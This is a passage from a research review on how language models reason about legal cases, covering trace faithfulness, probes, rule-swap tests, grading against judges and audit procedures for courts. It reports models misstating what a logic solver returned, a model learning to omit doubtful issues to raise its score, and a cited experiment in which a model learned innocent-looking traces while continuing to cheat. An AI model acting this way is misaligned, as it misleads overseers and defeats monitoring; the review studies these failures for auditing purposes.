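A positive number favours "innocent". After a sentence noting the large quantity and the distribution paraphernalia, the leaning moved sharply towards "guilty". It returned to roughly neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's explanation that the scale was for dieting and the bags were for food. The trace ended leaning towards "innocent" because the evidence of intent was inconclusive. In other cases too, the leaning shifted late, sometimes in the last few sentences, and in some it reversed.

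Each input in this test differs from the previous one by one sentence, so the swings show that the text of the trace affects the forced verdict. But the model may have just followed whichever argument came last instead of weighing them all. A researcher could check this by swapping the two sentences about the scale and bags. If the leaning then stayed near "guilty", the order would matter more than the content.

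A trace can drive the verdict and still contain poor legal reasoning. This one describes 28 grams as the threshold "for rebutting the claim of personal use", which misstates the presumption. It later treats the lack of evidence of sales as a problem for the prosecution, but the sentences the researchers quote don't discuss how the presumption affects what each side has to show.

Deleting sentences was less informative, partly because this test measured changes in the wording of later sentences, not in the verdict. Removing the sentence about the threshold affected another 16 sentences later, but the two share so many words that the model may have been copying the wording. Deleting facts from the indictment mainly affected the sentences that restated them.

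### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

JeaniceK and colleagues then trained probes on activations from 16 cases to predict the model's leaning without forcing it to give a verdict. The best was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activations before combining them. On new cases, it correctly predicted whether the model leaned toward guilty or innocent for up to 95% of sentences.

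Three of the other five kinds of probe were only about 23% to 33% accurate, apparently because they always predicted the same side. If so, always predicting the other side would have been about 67% to 77% accurate, and the attention probe clearly beat that. The remaining two kinds, linear probes and small neural networks, reached 85% and 89% at best, but only 72% and 81% when trained on just the last third of each trace. The researchers did not compare the probes with a classifier that only reads the trace, so the attention probe may have detected little that a reader could not see. The attention probe also did poorly on some judgments outside criminal law.

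In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes and forced answers to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from unfinished reasoning traces. For comparison, they used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the same text and judge whether it had indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer, so much of the trace added nothing to the decision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew along the trace, where zero means they grew together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS,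 the contrast between the tests was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227.

If the same holds in law, a trace is most likely to matter when the verdict is in doubt. JeaniceK and colleagues selected their 18 cases because the verdict varied between traces, so the late changes in those cases are weak evidence about clear ones. Chen and colleagues chose straightforward cases for the interaction audit and asked for a one-word answer. If the models wrote traces for those cases, they might argue at length for charges they would have named anyway.

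The criminal-case study has other limits. It was a five-day student project that used small models and cases written by a language model. Its measures also picked out different sentences as important, but the researchers could not tell whether the measures really conflict, because they had used resampling on one model and sentence deletion on another. They contrast this difference with high correlations in the work on mathematics, but Bogdan and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.20 between resampling and a test that blocks attention to a sentence. The methods seem to measure partly different things in any subject, so a result from only one of them is weak evidence that a sentence mattered.

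### Influences that a trace leaves out

The best-known evidence that reasoning traces can omit what influenced an answer comes from tests that add something to the prompt and check whether the trace acknowledges its influence. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study that added suggested answers. When the suggestion influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another study, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 59%, so the result depends heavily on the test. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may differ.

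Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used reasoning traces. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of three of the 13 papers on law and finance, but 13 papers are too few to estimate a rate for those fields.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they planted hints, the usual test classed at least 80% of three small models' traces as unfaithful. But replacing these traces with three dots often changed the answer (in up to 60% of cases for one model), so the traces had influenced it.

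When Gemma 3 4B was sampled 16 times, the chance that at least one trace mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. For the other two small models, it stayed below 50%. Extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was instead in the question's metadata.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating the two routes by which a hint can act. To measure the route through the trace, they gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with a trace it had written when the hint was present:

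indirect effect = p(hinted answer | original question, trace written with hint) − p(hinted answer | original question, original trace)

With the professor's suggestion, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The suggestion had changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that traces don't affect the verdict. It is less reassuring for a legal auditor, who may have only one trace and not know which hidden influence to look for. If a victim's occupation changes which arguments the model writes, each argument may look reasonable and the trace will still hide the bias.

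Macar and colleagues found a way to expose this kind of influence by comparing many traces. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates and changed only the candidate's name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity almost never came up in the traces, but sentences that made an interview more likely appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these groups, although the result was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés.

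The same method could extend the occupation swaps in the robbery case. A researcher could generate several hundred traces with a judge as the victim and several hundred with a volunteer, then compare which arguments appear in each set.

Traces can also be useful without being complete. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a trace contains enough evidence to detect a particular influence or behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept that traces have helped to catch models cheating on tasks, especially complex ones where the model needs the intermediate steps. They also cite an experiment in which a model rewarded for innocent-looking traces learned to write them while continuing to cheat. Training a legal model to write arguments that graders like could similarly improve the text without improving the basis for the verdict.

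### Changing the legal rule

If a model bases its verdict on the law it names, changing that law should change the verdict whenever that changes the correct answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested this on seven open models in *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026). They told the models to name the governing authority, and the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers.

For human rights cases, the researchers kept the facts fixed and asked first about Article 8 (private life) and then about Article 3 (torture and ill-treatment). In the six smaller models, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases. Rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in the five models they checked. An unchanged verdict can still be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither.

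A test on confidentiality agreements avoids this problem. In 12 of its 30 cases, the correct answer was "yes" for one contractual obligation and "no" for the other. The models changed their answer in 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases, little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each question.

Ordinary mistakes could explain even this result. The models' accuracy on the contract task ranged from 57.7% to 76.7%. If a model has accuracy a and its errors on the two questions are independent, its answer will change with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 51% to 64% for these models. Naming the right authority doesn't guarantee the right result, but this test cannot distinguish a model that disregards the authority from one that applies it with errors.

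Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" in excerpts from US judgments. This changed the model's choice of legal holding in at most 21.7% of cases. A lawyer could often identify the holding from the rest of the excerpt, so keeping the same answer isn't a fault in itself.

### Giving the reasoning to a logic solver

One way to make sure that written reasoning determines the answer is to have a separate program compute the answer from it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tried this on confidentiality agreements. Given a contract clause P and a statement H, the task was to decide whether P entails H, contradicts it or does neither. In logical terms:

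- P entails H if "P and not H" is impossible.
- P contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible.
- Otherwise, the answer is neutral.

Five models first answered directly. They then translated the clause and statement into logical formulas and predicted the answer a logic solver would return. Finally, the researchers ran the formulas through an actual solver, Z3. The last column shows how often the code was still unusable after three repair attempts.

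| Model | Direct answer | Model's formal reasoning | Z3 solver | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. Three of the five models scored higher when they did the formal reasoning themselves than when they answered directly, but only Claude improved much. Bad code explains part of the solver's poor results. Without the unusable cases, DeepSeek's accuracy with the solver would be about 59%, still lower than when it answered directly.

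The models often gave an answer that did not follow from their own formulas. Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model reports entailment or contradiction as the solver's result when the solver returned neutral. A reader who trusted such an answer would wrongly think it came from the formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when its unusable code is excluded.

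Writing out the formulas still seems to have influenced the models' answers. All five models did worse when the researchers kept the same detailed prompt but asked only for a label. Claude's accuracy was 83.0% with the formulas and 53.2% without them. Writing out an argument can therefore make a model's answer more accurate even when the argument does not logically support that answer.

With the solver, the answer always follows from the formulas, but the formulas can misstate the contract. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations. More often, the translation left out a necessary assumption. The solver therefore tended to answer "neutral" where the correct label was entailment, while models answering directly tended to make the opposite mistake.

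Lawyers might side with the models in some of these disagreements. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Wang and colleagues hold that this clause doesn't entail a ban on using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer might readily assume that the agreement does state it. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of labels (kappa 0.63), and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause was enough to support a statement. Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral answer into entailment or contradiction, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them.

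## How models' legal reasoning compares with that of judges and lawyers

Even if a model reaches its verdict through the reasoning in its trace, the legal argument there may be poor. Someone with legal training has to read and grade it to find out. Legal arguments are long, and two graders can easily value different things in them, so researchers have looked for ways to split the grading into smaller questions.

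### Grading an argument issue by issue

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each judgment into a tree, with the plaintiff's claim and the court's order at the top. Below them are the issues the court had to settle, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

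In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy demanded payment for a death. Paramedics had noted signs of choking on a rice cake, but the autopsy did not determine the cause of death. The tree splits the claim into two issues, whether the death was a sudden and fortuitous accident and whether choking caused it. The court accepted the first point but found too little proof of the second, so it dismissed the claim.

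A model reads the facts and the claim, then reasons its way to an order. A grader checks which of the tree's N lower issues the answer covers, and on which of those it reaches the court's conclusion:

score = 5 · (1 if the order is right, otherwise 0) + 2 · (issues covered / N) + 3 · (issues covered with the right conclusion / N)

For example, an answer with the right order that covers two of four issues and gets one of them right scores 5 + 1 + 0.75 = 6.75 out of 10.

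Lee and colleagues hired seven licensed lawyers to grade 44 answers, with 300 issues in total. The lawyers worked in two separate groups, and the groups' scores agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the reasoning alone may be lower, because half of the score depends only on whether the order matches the court's, which graders have little reason to dispute.

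The best model graders reached an agreement score of 0.74 with the lawyers, but they were too generous. One group of lawyers found that the answers missed 148 issues. The other group counted 17 of these as covered, while GPT-4.1 counted 103. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which graded the main experiments, was also more lenient than the lawyers, so the published coverage scores are probably too high.

Splitting up the grading by issue still made model graders more consistent with each other. Agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.82 when they used the issue lists, but only 0.26 when they read the court's full judgment and gave each answer one overall grade.

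An issue list is also limited to what the parties argued and what one court decided, so a model gets no credit for a good argument that nobody raised in court.

### Missed issues and wrong conclusions

Of 12 models, GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 5.71 out of 10, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest, 4.02. The lawyers graded answers but did not do the task themselves, so it is unclear how well a lawyer would score.

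In the insurance case, EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, missed issues because it did not work through the policy's conditions for an insured accident. OpenAI's o3 covered the right issues but erred by relying on the paramedics' notes and concluding that choking had caused the death.

Lee and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right conclusion on an issue, depending on how it had handled the smaller issues beneath it:

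| Model | Covered none of the smaller issues | Got at least one wrong | Got all that it covered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 34% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 29% | 91% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 46% | 21% | 88% |

Results were worse when a model got a smaller issue wrong than when it missed all the smaller issues. Lee and colleagues conclude that errors on smaller issues cause errors in the larger conclusions that depend on them. But a model could also settle on a result early and then write smaller conclusions to fit it. Grades alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the tests that cut or resample a trace are still necessary.

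The researchers also trained the smallest Gemma model to maximise this score. Its share of correct orders rose from 36% to 52%, but its issue coverage fell from 60% to 54%, apparently because it learned to leave out doubtful issues. When they instead gave the model without this training the statutes and precedents that the court had cited, coverage rose to 73%, but correct orders rose only to 39%. Missed issues seem to come partly from a lack of legal knowledge, which a lawyer or a search tool could supply.

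Models also have difficulty noticing what is absent when they review a finished judgment. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the charge, prison term or fine of Chinese criminal judgments, then had 14 models detect, classify and correct them. Qwen3-Max correctly identified whether a judgment contained an error in 92.0% of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 86.4%. But always answering "error" would score 82.3%, because 7,158 of the 8,700 judgments contained one.

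Correction was harder. Qwen3-Max's corrections were right 74.1% of the time and GPT-5.1's 50.9%. Qwen3-Max's F1 score, averaged over the possible charges, was 91 when it had to replace a wrong charge with a similar one, but only 23 when it had to add a charge the judgment had left out. The score of 23 is less certain because it comes from only 139 judgments.

Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Max with human annotators on 150 judgments. The annotators were better at correcting errors, scoring 70.1 against the model's 53.8. On detection, the two were almost equal, at 49.5 and 48.5. Near-perfect detection would score just under 50 if every judgment in the sample contained an error, so this comparison probably can't show who raises more false alarms.

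### Rules applied badly

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025), in *COURTREASONER*, set a more open task, which was to write the reasoning section of a US appeal court's opinion. They used 50 cases and five AI research systems that could search for precedents. US lawyers and paralegals graded 292 outputs from 0 to 4 on three questions:

- Is each cited authority relevant?
- Does the output identify all the conditions of the rule it cites?
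- Does the argument show that the facts meet those conditions?

More than 60% of the outputs contained an invalid argument, and more than 53% contained an irrelevant citation. But a single invalid argument was enough to count an output in that 60%, and outputs averaged about 1,000 to 5,000 words, depending on the system. The average grades were better. OpenAI's Deep Research tool, running GPT-4o, scored 3.08 out of 4 for the validity of its arguments when it defended the court's side.

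This figure fell to 2.25 when the tool had to argue for the losing side. Han and colleagues see this as a limit on the systems' ability to argue either side. But no lawyer did the same task for comparison, and lawyers would probably also find the losing side harder to defend, since a court had already rejected its case.

The researchers also removed one fact at a time, expecting the loss of an important fact to weaken the tool's arguments most. Removing the most important fact lowered the argument grade from 3.08 to 2.65, but removing the least important one lowered it almost as much, to 2.69. For these versions, the tool was also instructed to avoid the court's approach, which may explain most of the drop. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the tool distinguished important facts from unimportant ones.

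Individual errors are more informative. In *Visser v. Auto Alley*, o3 analysed whether a judgment was enforceable, which the court had no power to decide because the parties had agreed to the judgment and the court could not review it on appeal.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, made fewer basic errors in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, which used 30 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's written assessments with the court's in 22 of the cases.

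Even without instructions about these four steps, GPT-5.4 included 96% of them. The students rated the completeness of each step at 3.95 out of 5 on average, and at 4.45 when the prompt contained an expert's description of the steps. They found the most serious weaknesses in the last step, which requires the court to balance competing interests.

In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of copied paper for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point. It also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, but moved on without making that finding. The researchers suspect that conflicting decisions by Turkish courts influenced the model. The comparison on lawfulness was slightly unfair because the court relied on the parties' agreement that the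 interference had a legal basis, and GPT-5.4 had not received the parties' submissions.

Better reasoning did not produce better predictions. With the expert's description, GPT-5.4 predicted 77% of outcomes correctly, the same as it would have scored by always predicting a violation. Across 60 graded answers, the correlation between completeness and a correct prediction was only 0.08. The researchers conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. Their conclusion is sensible, but the correlation is weak support for it, because only about 13 of the predictions were wrong and most grades were near the top of the scale. Lee and colleagues studied 300 cases and found that answers with better issue scores were much more likely to reach the right order.

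GPT-5.4's assessments also show how much the form of grading matters. Three model graders ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did, but their grades for individual answers correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers therefore warn against replacing human graders with models. However, the students' agreement with each other on exact grades was also barely above chance, at 0.09, partly because they gave so many high grades. With human grades this noisy, even an ideal grader's correlation would be only about 0.5. The Korean lawyers agreed with each other far more, probably because they answered yes-or-no questions about specific issues.

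### Answers that change with the wording

US judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand a word. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing a trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means. He argued that models might capture ordinary usage because they learn from a wide range of text.

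*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by asking 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios, with each question worded in nine ways. Some versions changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once.

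That result exaggerates the problem a little, because some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as the question of whether the reader disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. But even after the researchers excluded the four wordings that caused the most disagreement, the models were unanimous only 33% of the time.

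The researchers also had about 30 people's answers to each scenario from an earlier survey. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, with the prompt wording that worked best and a cut-off chosen to fit the survey. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one scenario, a cracked bathtub leaks paint, and the policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water. Only 17% of people thought the policy applied, but GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability.

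The survey did not give people all nine wordings, so it cannot show how stable their answers would be. The models are also old, and they answered without reasoning first. Still, the results give judges good reason not to rely on a single query. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the broader claim that consulting models makes legal interpretation more objective. The judge still chooses the question, and a party could try different wordings until a model gives an answer that helps its case.

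### Strict rules and sympathetic facts

Experiments that give models and judges the same case can test whether they respond to the same facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the account portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

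Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of students who had taken part in the earlier experiment, and changing the prompt did not make it behave like the judges. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, about eight per version, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how strongly sympathy affects judges in general.

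In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran later compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a driver injures a friend in a car accident and the court must decide which state's law applies. They varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law set a fixed rule or a flexible standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges made errors even when a fixed rule applied.

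Both experiments suggest that models follow formal rules more strictly than judges do. Whether this is a fault depends on what the law requires. Strictness is a strength when a fixed rule determines which state's law applies, because departing from the rule out of sympathy for the plaintiff would be unfair to the defendant.

Other rules require a court to use judgment, for example to decide whether someone acted reasonably, whether a restriction was proportionate, or whether a defendant's circumstances justify a lighter sentence. Ignoring the human details in these cases would misapply the law. The best evidence of such a weakness in models is GPT-5.4's shallow treatment of necessity in the human rights cases, because neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested a question where sympathy should have affected the result.

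Judges may also depart from a rule because they see it would produce a bad result in an unusual case. Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. They point out that most people would not consider the students, whose decisions were similar to GPT-4o's, qualified to be judges.

In Wu's simulated jury trials, defendants' emotional statements changed some of the models' verdicts. Those verdicts were uncertain to begin with, whereas in Posner and Saran's cases, precedent or a rule pointed to an answer. Models may therefore respond to sympathy when the outcome is uncertain but not when the law is clear. An experimenter could test this by adding the same sympathetic details to clear and uncertain versions of one case.

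### Which differences appear in newer models

Studies of older models can't show whether the same weaknesses persist, so the evidence is uneven:

| Difference from expert reasoning | Newer models that showed it | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed issues | Qwen3-Max, when a judgment left out a charge | GPT-5.4 rarely skipped a step of a well-known legal test |
| Badly applied rules | GPT-5.4 | Three students graded 22 cases on one right |
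| Answers that depend on wording | None; GPT-4 and other older models showed it | The models answered without reasoning first |
| Little response to sympathy | GPT-5 | The law already pointed to an answer |
| Response to emotional statements | Claude Opus 4.6 | Many statements also contained legal arguments |

GPT-5.4's successor came out before the human rights study was finished, and none of these studies covers the strongest models now available. The test of ordinary meaning would be the easiest to repeat, because it needs only short questions and the survey answers already exist.

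### Are judges held to the same standard?

One objection is that these comparisons hold models to a standard that judges don't meet. Sympathy affected the federal judges even though the law made it irrelevant. The legal realists, American scholars and judges active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that judges often reach a decision by intuition and then write reasons to support it. If so, a published judgment shows how a court justifies its decision but may not show what led the judge to it.

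This is a strong objection to some comparisons. The issue lists and the human rights grades fairly compare a model's written argument with a court's, because they use published judgments as their reference. But the interaction audit examines what influences a model's score. Nobody has run it on a judge, so a low reliability ratio doesn't show that a model's reasons are worse than a judge's.

Bad reasons are unacceptable despite this objection, because the law restricts what may influence a judge as well as what a judge may write. A judge with money at stake in a case has to step aside, even if they could write a flawless opinion.

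Written reasons are also useful when a judge writes them after deciding. They give the losing party something specific to appeal, and they commit the court to treating similar cases alike. A judge who can't find a defensible reason for a decision may change it. A model's reasons can check its verdict in this way only if the verdict depends on what it writes.

If many courts used the same model, its bias could recur in all of them, whereas one judge's sympathies affect that judge's cases, and colleagues may have opposite sympathies. But a model's biases are much easier to measure than a judge's, because researchers can give it the same case hundreds of times with one fact changed.

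The fairest test would give judges and models the same altered cases. Some judges could read the shovel case as written, while others read a version in which Bob kills Charlie with his fists. Each would rate how strongly the facts support charging Andy with assault. If the shovel raised the judges' ratings too, judges would share the model's mistake, and replacing the model with a judge would not necessarily remove it.

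## Deciding how far to rely on a model's legal judgment

Courts and law firms have to decide whether to use a model long before anyone can fully explain its judgments. Swap tests, audits and expert grading can still guide that decision, provided the people who run them decide in advance how they would respond to each possible result.

How far to rely on a model also depends on how it will be used. If a firm uses a model to find precedents that a lawyer then reads, the lawyer can discard the bad ones. A tool that recommends a charge to a judge has to meet a higher standard. An auditor should therefore start by writing down the kinds of case the model will handle, the form its answers will take and who will check them, then collect past cases of those kinds.

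### Which tests to run

The first three tests in the table can rule a model out, and they need only ordinary text.

| Question | With the model's weights | Through an interface that returns only text | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer stay the same when a fact that should not matter changes? | Compare the output scores of both versions | Request many answers to each version | Bar the use if such changes alter the answer more often than harmless paraphrases do |
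| Does the answer change when a decisive fact or rule changes? | Compare the scores, and patch activations to locate a failure | Request many answers to each version | Bar the use in any kind of case where the model often misses the change |
| How often is the answer wrong? | Test past cases that were not in the training data | The same, though the training data may be unknown | Bar the use if the model makes more serious errors than current practice |
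| Do unexpected facts influence the answer? | Run the interaction audit, with checks on the extraction | Rewrite the case without one or two facts at a time | Limit the use until swap tests show whether the influence changes answers |
| Would a lawyer accept the written reasons? | Have lawyers grade them issue by issue | The same | Limit the use to issues that the model handles well |
| Does the answer depend on the written reasons? | Resample the trace or stop it early | Compare the arguments in many answers | If it does not, do not present the reasons as the basis for the answer |

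A model is suitable for use under review if it passes the first three tests and has no unresolved problem from the others. None of the tests justifies letting it decide cases alone.

The reliability ratio alone is not enough to decide whether a use is acceptable, because it depends on the labels and on how the extraction divides the score. In the robbery case, it hardly changed when SaulLM's answer did. The individual effects are more useful because they show which facts to vary in swap tests.

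A test needs many cases to detect rare errors reliably. A model that wrongly changes its answer in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-case test without an error, but a 74% chance if the test has 30 cases.

### What a text-only interface hides

An auditor who sees only a model's text output can estimate a charge's probability by asking for the same judgment many times. This works well when the model is undecided. Suppose a phrase adds 0.93 to the log-odds of a one-word charge, the amount that "with a shovel" added to SaulLM's score. If the probability is 50% without the phrase, the phrase raises it to 72%. The auditor needs about 75 answers with the phrase and 75 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

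If the probability is already 99%, the same phrase raises it only to 99.6%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 answers to each version to detect the change. Text-only tests should therefore include many borderline cases, where a bad influence is easier to detect.

Some commercial interfaces also return probabilities for the most likely tokens, which makes much of this sampling unnecessary. But the auditor still can't replace embeddings, probe activations or patch them. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning trace, so the auditor can't cut or resample the original. A provider may also update a model without changing the product name, so the auditor should record the exact version and repeat the tests after every update.

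A court could use its contract to require the provider to give an independent auditor access to the model's weights, or to run the full audit on cases that the court selects and keeps secret until the test.

### A charge recommendation shown to a judge

SaulLM would be a poor choice for a criminal court that wants a tool to read an account of the facts and recommend a charge to the judge. In the robbery case, its answer changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer instead of a judge. If changing the victim's role also changed its answer in other cases, but harmless paraphrases did not, the first test would rule it out.

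BAI-Law answered "robbery" for all five occupations, so it passed the first test on that one case. Chen and colleagues do not report the second test, which would swap Andy's and Bob's acts in the shovel case. The court would have to run that test itself, on many cases.

A court could test a tool on 300 closed cases with one defendant and 300 in which several defendants clearly acted separately, changing the victim's occupation, the defendant's own act and any co-defendant's act one at a time. If the tool passed with single defendants but its judgment of a defendant often changed when a co-defendant's act did, the court could limit the tool to cases with one defendant.

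The judge's review must also be able to catch the tool's mistakes. A judge who sees the recommendation first may look for facts that support it, and the recommendation alone does not show whether the tool relied on a bad reason. The judge should read the file and record a provisional charge before seeing the tool's answer. A second judge who has not seen the recommendation can then review the cases where the first judge changed the charge.

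This order also helps keep the accuracy figures reliable. If judges tend to follow the tool, its recommendations will match their decisions more often, even when the tool has not improved. With the provisional charges, the court has a record that the tool did not influence.

### Whether the audit's results apply to newer models

Chen and colleagues audited models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on simple cases, which the models answered briefly and without reasoning first. They found that illegitimate effects made up more than half of the salient strength. A larger, newer model might keep track of several defendants much better, or it might have the same fault in longer and more complicated cases, so a court that wants to use a 2026 model has to test that model.

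The procedure transfers to other models more easily than the results do, because the number of masked versions does not depend on the model's size. But each run takes more computation on a larger model, and a model that reasons before answering needs many more runs, so the full audit may be practical for only a few cases.

More fundamentally, Chen and colleagues do not show that a low ratio predicts errors on new cases. An auditor could test this with several hundred cases that a model judges correctly. The auditor would compare each case's ratio with the level expected by chance, then make the same kinds of edits to every case, such as changing a co-defendant's weapon. If a low ratio is a useful warning, the model should make more errors on the edited low-ratio cases than on the other edited cases.

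That test should also include a simpler predictor, the gap between the model's scores for its chosen charge and the next most likely one. When the gap is small, a minor influence can change the answer. If the gap predicted errors as well as the ratio did, an auditor could find risky cases without asking 16 people to label phrases.

### Do reasons matter if the answers are right?

Chen and colleagues liken their audit to procedural fairness, and ordinary accuracy tests to outcome fairness. Procedural fairness concerns how a court reaches a decision, including whether the people affected can answer the case against them, while outcome fairness concerns whether the decision is right.

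There is a serious argument for judging models only by outcomes. If one model gives the wrong charge in 2% of cases and another in 5%, choosing the second because its reasons look better means three more wrong charges per hundred cases. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, even though nobody fully understands how. A court could likewise rely on a well-tested model without an explanation of its judgments.

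But this argument works only if the error rate applies to the case at hand. Suppose 1% of a court's cases resemble the shovel case. A test of 1,000 cases would include about ten of them, and a model that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. Even if it got some wrong, its overall accuracy would hardly change.

Chen and colleagues describe testing accurate models as a long search for rare errors. They consider auditing a model's reasons more efficient, because an audit can find a fault even in a case the model judged correctly. That is plausible, but the audit does not show how often the fault produces a wrong answer. Once the auditor knows what to look for, a targeted test of several hundred unusual cases can show this.

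Reasons also let people contest a decision. A 98% accuracy rate gives Andy nothing specific to dispute, but if Andy learns that a recommendation relied on the shovel, Andy can point out that Bob used it.

Sometimes more than one charge is legally defensible, and accuracy can't settle which one the judge should choose. Chen and colleagues argue that in these cases a model's bad inference patterns influence a choice that belongs to the judge. Their argument is strongest where judges usually follow the model's recommendation. Where the judge decides independently and writes the reasons, the defendant can contest those reasons instead of the model's.

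Testing a model's outcomes may be enough for a tool that sorts incoming documents, where staff can quickly notice and correct a mistake, but not for a conviction or a sentence, where errors are hard to discover and the defendant has a right to respond to the reasons for the decision. Those decisions need sound reasons, and if the court does not know the model's reasons, a judge who is willing to reach a different result has to supply them.

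### Repairing a model's reasons

Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to improve a model's inference patterns, but they report no tests of them. One is to give extra training weight to cases that the model judges correctly but with a low ratio. Another is to train two models together and penalise differences between their interactions, on the assumption that sound patterns are more likely to be shared. This second method could remove noise, but it could also preserve shared mistakes, such as the influence of "death" on both legal models in the shovel case.

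They also propose creating counterfactual cases that target the faults an audit finds. For example, a developer could write versions of the robbery case with different victims but the same correct charge. Other versions could swap the defendants' acts, so that each person's correct charge changes. The second kind is necessary because a model trained only on the first could learn to ignore changes in general.

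The most ambitious proposal, from Chen and colleagues, is to add the ratio to the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a better score. They would also penalise the model for choosing words that strengthen illegitimate interactions. Auditing 10,000 training cases once would take more than 10 million runs of the model, and experts would have to label 100,000 phrases. The developer would also have to repeat the runs as training changed the model.

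Training on the ratio could make it unreliable, because a model can raise the ratio without improving its judgments. Suppose the phrase "a judge", which gives the victim's occupation, adds 0.2 to the score for robbery by itself. The audit counts this effect as illegitimate. After training, the phrase might add 0.2 only when "belongings" is also visible, and the scoring rule would count this joint effect as legitimate because "belongings" is a relevant phrase. But the full account always mentions the belongings, so the victim's occupation would influence the judgment as much as before.

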